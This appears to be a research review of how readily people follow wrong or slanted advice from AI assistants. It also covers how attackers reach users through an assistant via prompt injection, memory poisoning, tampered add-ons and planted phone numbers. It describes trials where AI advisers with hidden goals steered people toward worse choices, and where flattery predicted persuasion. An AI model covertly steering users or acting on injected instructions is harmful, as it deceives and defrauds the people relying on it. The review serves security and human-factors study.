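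Even if people mildly prefer human advice, a compromised assistant may not be at a disadvantage. These studies mostly measure which source people would choose or think well of, and someone who has asked an assistant a question has already made that choice. The averages are also weak evidence of whether people follow wrong advice, as an attacker needs them to.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain the mixed results. Across 346 effects from 129 datasets, the only unique predictor of how far people moved toward advice was information about the adviser that suggested their advice would be good. An AI label may work the same way, making advice more credible where people expect AI to do well and less credible where they don't.

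### Labels on persuasive text

Several governments have proposed requiring labels on AI-written text, partly in the hope that readers will treat it more critically. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labels change how persuasive such text is in a study of 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

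The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Messages with the AI label raised support by 1.04 points less than those with the human-expert label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. Inattention can't explain these results, because about 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it. Among older people, however, the AI label reduced persuasion by about three points compared with the human-expert label.

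The AI label therefore didn't protect readers, but it wouldn't have given an attacker much extra credibility either. The experiment used only four messages, all about policies on which most people had weak views. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the messages were logical and full of evidence, a style readers may find credible whoever wrote them. A label might matter more for a personal story or an appeal to emotion.

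Other experiments have found a penalty for AI authorship, depending on what the researchers measured. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which revealing that an AI had written some advice made people rate the source as less competent but did not change their opinion of the advice or their intention to use it. In another, people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written, especially when the human label named an expert. But when researchers hid the source of legal advice, people were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, so the text itself must have been more convincing.

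### Four experiments with a persuasive assistant

A single message leaves out much of how people use an assistant, such as asking it questions and learning how often it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that included both.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, which gave it a track record over the first four questions. A helpful adviser was always right, a mixed one was right half the time, and an unhelpful one was always wrong. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. In some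 groups, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
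| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5, conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another participant, conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Experiments 1 (123 students) and 2 (128 students) used a fifth question that the participant was unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. In Experiment 1, people who saw the correct answers learned to rely less on the unhelpful assistant, but most still followed it after four wrong answers in a row. In Experiment 2, where nobody saw the correct answers, the track record made no difference.

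Experiment 3 made it harder for the assistant to persuade people. For each of the 420 students, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned students to see or not see the correct answers, which confirmed that people needed this feedback to adjust their trust. Among students who didn't get it, the assistant talked 38% out of their correct answer if its earlier advice had been right and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

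Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. It included 263 decision-makers recruited online. Their fifth question was one they had answered confidently, whether rightly or wrongly. Over all five questions, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human persuaders 65% of the time, counting questions on which the two sides had agreed from the start. When the advice on the fifth question was wrong, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of decision-makers and the human persuaders 33%.

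The human persuaders were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 would beat an expert or a practised fraudster. They often knew little about the question, and nearly half the time they had to argue against their own initial answer. They gave up the position they were arguing for in 6.4% of conversations, while GPT-5 never did.

A helpful record benefited GPT-5 much more than human persuaders. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one, but the human persuaders' record made no significant difference. This resembles Dietvorst's finding that mistakes reduce trust in a machine more than trust in a person. Even so, GPT-5 with a mixed record did about as well as a human with a perfect one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently, and so treat a machine's past answers as a better guide to its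 future ones. Alternatively, the human persuaders' explanations may have revealed how little they knew, even when their answers were right.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI assistant starts high and is lost through visible errors more than it is gained through success. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record, and the rise to 90% after a helpful record was not significant. However, GPT-5 was right more often on those first questions than on the last one, which inflated the starting figure. A fairer comparison put it at 74%. The helpful record then added 16 points and the mixed record took away 19, so gains and losses mattered about equally. With either starting figure, an attacker wouldn't have to wait for an assistant to build up trust.

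Participants' opinions of the assistant did not protect them much. In Experiment 1, people rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its final answer. They also thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

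The assistant was only modestly more persuasive when it was right. Across all four experiments, in disagreements where its track record could not explain the result, people sided with it 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The gap was about 17 percentage points when people were 90% confident in their first answer, but it almost disappeared when they were 50% confident. People tend to consult assistants about things they are unsure of, so correct advice may often have little advantage over wrong advice.

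These rates are probably near the upper end of what to expect. Other persuasion experiments typically shift opinions by 5 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, compared with up to 48 here. The questions were factual and had little emotional importance, participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the adviser always disagreed on the last question, which left a lot of room for change. All five conversations took place in one session, so the experiments didn't test how people treat an assistant they have used for months.

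### The label and what comes with it

Experiment 3 partly separates the label from the argument. The one-line hint named "the LLM Assistant" as its source and stated an answer without giving reasons. It persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. About 3% would have been expected to switch by chance, so the hint had some effect, but the conversation added much more. People may give some weight to any recommendation, and the experiment had no matching hint from a person, so it isn't clear how much of the hint's effect came from the AI label.

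In Experiment 4, nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly identified it as an AI. Of those who talked to a person, 53% thought they had talked to an AI, and their guesses had no clear relation to whether they were persuaded (51% of one group and 47% of the other were). People made these guesses afterwards and the researchers did not assign them at random, but the result suggests that GPT-5's advantage came mainly from what it wrote.

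GPT-5 typically wrote 237 characters per message, compared with 56 for the human persuaders, and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13%. Because length, fluency and reasoning appeared together in GPT-5's messages, the experiment can't show which of them persuaded people. A long answer may give a user good reasons or only look well informed.

Speed is a less likely explanation because the researchers delayed GPT-5's replies, and the typical gap between messages was 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 32 for people. Speed may still matter elsewhere. Efendić and colleagues, in a paper included in Qin's meta-analysis, found that slow responses undermine trust in an algorithm's predictions but not in a person's.

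The effect of tone is harder to assess. Jones and colleagues analysed the models' opening messages and found that flattery was the only feature that predicted success. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the opening message contained flattery. They did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations could explain the link. They also cite an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which people who received no feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. If assistants have the same effect, users could come to trust an assistant more because it shares their mistakes.

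*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human-like voice also makes advice more credible. In the study, 81 people chose a diagnosis for each of eight short descriptions of symptoms. They then heard an AI recommend a diagnosis, in either a human-like or a plainly synthetic voice, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so the words were the same in both voices.

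People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them, and in 1.2% when it agreed with them. Making the AI's voice more human-like had no detectable effect, although participants clearly heard the two voices as different. The human-like voice included breaths and hesitations such as "ähm". Hesitations can affect how confident a speaker sounds, so they may have offset any benefit of sounding human. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the quality of a synthetic voice did influence people's choices. Their own sample was small and came mostly from their networks. None of the diagnoses counted as correct, so the experiment measured how much the AI influenced people but not whether that influence was harmful.

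### Is there a single figure for the extra credibility?

No single figure can describe how much credibility advice gains from an AI label, because even the direction of the effect depends on the task and on the human source used for comparison. In Logg's experiments with numerical estimates, labeling advice as an algorithm's rather than ordinary people's increased the weight participants gave it by 0.10 to 0.16. In Gallegos's experiment, the effect of an AI label on a policy message was somewhere between 2.9 points lower and 0.8 points higher than that of a human expert label. These results use different scales and different human sources, so averaging them would be meaningless. Qin's overall averages mostly describe which source people prefer, so they can't be used to estimate extra compliance with bad advice.

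The most relevant figure for a compromised assistant is probably the 30-point gap in Experiment 4 between GPT-5 and human persuaders arguing for wrong answers. The gap reflects the combined effect of every difference between the AI and the human persuaders, and an attacker would benefit from all of them, but it applies only to quiz questions and amateur persuaders. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff are more vulnerable to a corrupted assistant than to a fraudulent email would have to compare the two directly.

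## How often do people accept wrong or slanted advice from language models?

People often accept wrong or slanted advice from language models, but the rate depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count as acceptance. In one trial, an AI agent's randomly chosen preferences determined about 72% of professional analysts' decisions. In another, members of the public ignored about half of the useful medical suggestions they received. None of these trials involved an outside attacker. In most of them, the researchers controlled the advice, so they knew when it was wrong or one-sided.

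### Doctors and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of AI would still adopt its mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual reference materials. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half got the recommendations unchanged.

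Three other physicians, who didn't know which group they were marking, scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with unchanged advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it.

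These averages understate the effect of a single planted error, because the second group still received correct advice in half its cases. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, physicians who received a planted error put the right diagnosis first only about 62% of the time, about 29 percentage points less often than the other group. The groups may not have done equally well, since a doctor who spotted one error might have trusted the correct recommendations less.

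In a reply, Zwaan and colleagues say that the result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. They are right that the trial can't distinguish the two, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The trial also had no group working without advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm done by wrong advice with the help given by right advice. The older medical studies that Goddard pooled avoided this second problem by comparing people who had wrong advice with people who had none.

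However, the reply doesn't show that automation bias was absent. People can trust a machine's advice too much even if they would have trusted a colleague's equally. To demonstrate the bias, researchers would need to show that the physicians had good reason to doubt the recommendations and gave that reason too little weight. This is plausible, since the physicians had the case descriptions, reference materials and training in critical evaluation. But a diagnostic score doesn't reveal whether a doctor compared the advice with the case, or how clearly the case contradicted it. Automation bias is therefore a reasonable explanation of the result, but the trial doesn't establish that it was the cause.

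The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. If doctors would accept the same errors from any credible source, teaching them about AI would leave much of the problem unsolved, and they would need better ways to check claims in general. The trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every participant had taken it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy on 72 physicians.

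### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer and look elsewhere. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people do this when an AI is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text seldom mentions such details, and the language model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

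In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups chose whether to consult the model on each question, but in Study 4 its answer appeared automatically. Studies 2 to 4 also included groups who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Study | Money at stake? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
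|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people with AI answered correctly 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so AI answers must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. They were also much more confident, with an average rating of 75.9 in Study 2, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

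Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They consulted the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3, and got more answers right. They also declined somewhat more often in Studies 3 and 4, but still far less often than people without AI. In Study 3, the shares in the table imply that people with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without it lost less than 1 cent.

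Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the AI was nearly always wrong. Their argument is too strong, since the participants didn't know that. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who expected the AI to be right about films 80% of the time would have been correct to use its answers. That expectation wouldn't have been foolish, since GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others when the researchers tested them.

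The experiments show that people failed to recognise a kind of question on which their assistant was unreliable, and that a confident wrong answer stopped most of them from admitting they didn't know. These findings don't prove that people were irrational, but an attacker would benefit from both. It is unclear how far they apply beyond film trivia, or to an assistant that is usually right. The researchers also didn't record whether people who overruled the AI had looked the answer up.

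People also adopt wrong answers to problems that, unlike film trivia, they could work out themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) reported three experiments with 1,372 people. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong but a little thought corrects it, and secretly varied whether the AI's advice was right. According to a summary by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Incentives and time pressure did not eliminate the pattern.

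Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding their own intuition and reasoning. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave propose adding a System 3 for artificial cognition outside the brain. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two.

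The term describes how a person reached an answer, which can't be determined from the answer alone. Someone who read the AI's reasoning carefully and found it convincing would make the same mistake as someone who barely looked at it. But the puzzles do show that people aren't protected just because advice is easy to check. Participants needed only some thought to check it, with no special knowledge or outside source, and many still got the answer wrong.

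### Advice on questions without a right answer

Much professional work involves choices on which competent people can disagree. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make these choices themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested this assumption in a trial with 50 professional analysts, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026).

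The analysts' job was to estimate whether a farm advisory programme had raised productivity at a fictional cooperative, and then to recommend expanding or ending it. They worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions that came before the recommendation:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs
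- whether to compare the farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments for other differences, or the changes in their productivity over time
- whether to assess the programme for all members or only for the farms that had enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

Both options in each decision were defensible. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about any of this.

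On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened anyway, since someone who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time by chance. The agent's support raised the chance that a participant chose an option by 72 percentage points, which is a better measure of its influence. The results are what one would see if participants followed the agent on 72% of decisions and ignored it on the other 28%.

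Part of the reason is that the agent usually spoke first. On 77% of decisions, it stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. On 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also changed participants' minds. Those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

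The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. The agent's support for expanding or ending the programme changed the likelihood of that recommendation by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. One reason for the uncertainty is that each person made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions. Those earlier decisions may also have largely determined the recommendation, because they affected the estimate it was based on. In an exploratory analysis, the four randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That result is tentative because the study had only 50 people and 16 possible combinations of preferences.

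When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. This doesn't prove that they were unaware of its influence, because people defending a choice normally give their reasons and not where they heard them. Still, a reader could learn very little from these justifications about how much the agent had contributed.

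The 86% figure measures deference, which is how far people's choices follow the agent's. It doesn't measure over-reliance, which requires wrong advice, because neither option was wrong. An analyst persuaded by an honest argument for a reasonable method made no mistake, and the trial can't separate such analysts from those who simply went along. The result still matters for security because someone who wants a particular conclusion may not need to introduce an error. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors will find nothing wrong with the choice of a reasonable method.

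The trial was small and used one task with invented data. Unlike an ordinary assistant, the agent also had instructions to take a side. Even without them, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so an agent's default choices could influence many analyses in the same direction. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so registration offers less protection against fitting the analysis to the results. Such fitting is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points, but the weaker findings deserve more caution.

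Refusing the agent's help would have had drawbacks too. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes instead of 90. The agent prevented errors that a reviewer can find, but it also influenced choices that a reviewer would probably accept.

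Another experiment tested slanted advice on decisions that did have a best option. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published it in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes it. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again. Some advisers were neutral, while others had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option.

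The slanted advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 points in emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful. Slanted advice can therefore lead people to worse choices, although someone who rates an option more highly may not go on to buy it.

### When people ignore good advice

The clearest evidence that people don't simply defer to language models comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). If they did, a model that gave good advice would make them perform about as well as the model. The study gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what conditions might be responsible and what to do, with choices ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants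 used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

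Some of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Users then left out about half of the relevant conditions they could have used, even assuming that every relevant one they listed came from the model.

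These users chose among the models' suggestions rather than deferring to them, but they chose poorly. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than a random pick from the models' suggestions. In signal detection theory, this is a low d′, meaning a weak ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, which can lead someone both to reject good advice and to accept bad advice.

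Inconsistent advice made the task harder. Two users described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is dangerous bleeding around the brain. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. Neither user could have known from their own conversation that the other had received the opposite advice.

Doctors also neglect good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which one group of physicians could use a language model and the other had only conventional resources. The physicians with the model diagnosed only marginally better, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In the ten datasets Berger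 and colleagues reanalysed, people rejected most of the correct AI advice that contradicted them.

The form of the advice may explain some of the difference between these results and the Anthropic trial. Bean's participants had to describe their symptoms, draw out suggestions and choose among them. The analysts heard a specific recommendation, with reasons, from an agent ready to carry it out, so agreeing took the least effort. If effort is the explanation, people's tendency to ignore a chatbot's advice offers little protection against an agent that does the work itself. No trial has tested this by giving people the same advice in both forms. The models in Bean's study are also several generations old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

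### Experts and novices

Experts sometimes check an agent's work more carefully than novices do. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a study of 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science, who thought aloud while completing a hiring test with an agent's help. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less of the test.

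IT之家 reports that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference, and everyone in it knew the statistical methods, so it didn't compare experts with true novices. The participants were also new to farming, which may have made them less sure of their own views on questions such as how to measure a farm's productivity.

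The two results are compatible if expertise mainly helps people find errors. An expert can recognise invalid code that a novice would accept, but when both options are valid, there is no error to find. Expertise also helps only if people use it, and Qazi's physicians had the training to question a wrong diagnosis. In experiments where someone else controls the expert's agent, the expert must also notice the interference.

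Older research gives some reason to doubt experts' own accounts of how much advice influences them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, as heavily as the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement. The experiment involved no AI, which supports Zwaan's point that bad information can mislead people without a machine. It also suggests that an organisation can't find out how much an assistant influences its experts by asking them.

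## How can an attacker reach users through their own assistant?

In the trials of wrong and slanted advice, the researchers controlled the assistant from the start, but an outside attacker has to influence it first. The assistant must then pass on harmful advice or propose a harmful action, and the user must comply. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, call this agent-mediated deception and divide it into two stages, in which the attacker manipulates the agent and then uses it against its user. Treating the assistant's output and the user's response as separate steps makes it easier to see where each defence works.

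### The attack as a chain

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(success) = P(influence) × P(harmful output | influence) × P(compliance | influence and harmful output)

Suppose a fraudster sends a doctored supplier document to 1,000 companies whose assistants help check payments. The document influences 20% of the assistants. Half of those recommend the fraudulent payment, and 60% of the employees who see the recommendation approve it. The attack succeeds at 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6% of the companies, or 60 of them. The table shows how this number changes with different defences, and if nobody has to approve the payment.

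| Change | Step affected | Assistants influenced | Harmful recommendations | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| Filtering of incoming documents halves the rate of influence | Influence | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Screening blocks the cruder half of the recommendations | Harmful output | 200 | 50 | 45 |
| Training lowers compliance from 60% to 50% | Compliance | 200 | 100 | 50 |
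| The agent pays without asking anyone | Compliance | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the losses, so a defence can protect users without changing how they behave. A cut of ten percentage points prevents more losses when it is made to a lower probability. Cutting the rate of influence by ten points prevents 30 payments, compared with ten for the same cut in compliance.

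The screening row assumes that employees approve 30% of the crude recommendations and 90% of the polished ones. Screening that catches only the crude ones halves the harmful output but reduces losses by just a quarter. The compliance rate rises from 60% to 90%, although the employees are no more careless. A company that measured compliance before installing the screening would therefore overestimate how well its staff would catch the polished recommendations that remained.

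Some attacks don't need the user's agreement, so they don't rely on automation bias, which matters only when a person still has to act on the assistant's output. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes EchoLeak, an exploit in which an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data using the victim's permissions, without the victim clicking on anything.

Existing defences act on different steps of the attack. To keep outsiders from influencing Copilot, Microsoft (2026) filters out known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside material, and lets users view and delete what the assistant has stored. Other measures, such as software that screens an agent's proposed actions, limit what a misled assistant can say or do. In The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), two search specialists argue that Google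 should take business phone numbers only from its vetted databases. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes a way to stop language models from naming software packages that don't exist. To make users less likely to comply with a misled assistant, the security company PointGuard AI's guide *OWASP ASI09* recommends explicit confirmation by a person and visual cues that make high-impact actions stand out.

### Where attackers get in

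According to Li and colleagues, attackers most often reach an agent through the material it reads. For example, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV can skew a recruitment assistant's recommendation. False information can also work without hidden instructions. The security company Aurascape describes scammers who planted false airline phone numbers on compromised government and university websites, blogs and review pages. An assistant that repeats such a number is working normally from bad information, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would not catch it.

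Attackers can also reach users through an assistant's stored memory. Many assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, and an attacker who plants one false note can affect answers long afterward. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini that produced wrong answers weeks later, when the user may have forgotten the page or document that caused them. Microsoft adds that a note telling an assistant to trust a website may also lead it to trust comments that strangers post there.

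Agents also depend on tools and add-ons that other people write. A tampered tool can return false information or suggest a next step that the agent treats as part of its task. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) examines an attack in which a malicious add-on leads a coding agent to recommend a software package the attacker chose.

The company that runs an assistant doesn't need to break in, because it already writes the assistant's instructions. Schneier on Security's *AI and Trust* (2024) calls internet services "double agents" that secretly work for their corporate owners, and predicts that AI will be the same. The essay argues this without giving evidence that any particular company does it. But such instructions can work. In the trials of slanted advice, Anthropic's analysts mostly adopted the methods that their agent had been told to favour. When the company is the attacker, the probability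 of influence in the chain is 1, and defences against prompt injection don't help because the instruction comes from someone with the authority to give it.

### How this differs from phishing

Phishing is fraud using a message that falsely appears to come from someone the recipient trusts. The message is usually unsolicited, so a careful recipient has a reason to question it. But users of an assistant have started the exchange themselves and are waiting for a result. Li and colleagues, who tested 303 people with compromised agents, describe this as a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

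A suspicious email carries clues, such as an unfamiliar sender or an odd web address, and many email systems mark messages from outside the organisation. When an assistant summarises the same email, the attacker's claim appears in the assistant's usual style, next to information from reliable sources. If the summary omits the clues, training people to look for them doesn't help. Dan Lasker, one of the researchers behind a study of false phone numbers, makes a similar point in Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). He says, as an impression rather than a measured finding, that people have learned to distrust links in emails and texts but fully trust a phone number that an AI presents as fact.

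Fraud through an assistant has much in common with older search fraud. People who look up a phone number with an ordinary search engine also start the exchange themselves, and scammers were planting false numbers in search results long before AI answers existed. An assistant can make the attacker's job harder, because it may discard the planted material before the user sees it. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) cites a study from Fudan University in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search results. However, methods designed for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers.

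### Human-agent trust exploitation

OWASP (2025) lists this problem as "human-agent trust exploitation" (ASI09), the ninth of the ten most critical security risks for agentic applications in 2026. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community led by a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. It released the list in December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors.

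According to OWASP's summary, given by project co-lead Sotiropoulos, the category covers attacks that get people to approve something unsafe or fraudulent because they trust an agent's output too much. The attacker may deceive users, play on their emotions or use "fake explainability", which presumably means a convincing but false account of why the agent recommends something. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* also includes attacks that use this trust to extract sensitive information.

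Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI09 with an assistant that calls a supplier payment safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A false entry in the assistant's memory has influenced that verification, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. OWASP lists memory poisoning as a separate risk, which covers the attacker's influence on the assistant, while ASI09 covers the employee's compliance. An organisation that recorded only the memory poisoning might repair the memory and never ask why the employee approved the payment.

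ASI09 has less evidence behind it than some other categories on the list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and wrote that its risks were not theoretical. They named an example incident for six of the ten risks but not for ASI09, and the supplier payment is only an illustration. Among the proposed remedies, Sotiropoulos's general advice includes requiring approval for each action, and PointGuard AI recommends confirmation by a person, but the attacks ASI09 describes succeed by obtaining that approval.

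### False phone numbers

The clearest real harm comes from false customer-service numbers. The Washington Post reported that Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to his cruise ship and searched Google for Royal Caribbean's phone number. He called one that he said was highlighted in the AI Overview, the AI-written answer that Google shows with some search results. The impostor who answered knew the shuttle's price and its pickup points in Venice, and plausibly explained some fees that Rivlin questioned. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two more false charges appeared the next day, so he cancelled his card and got the charges reversed. The reporter then found that both Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines.

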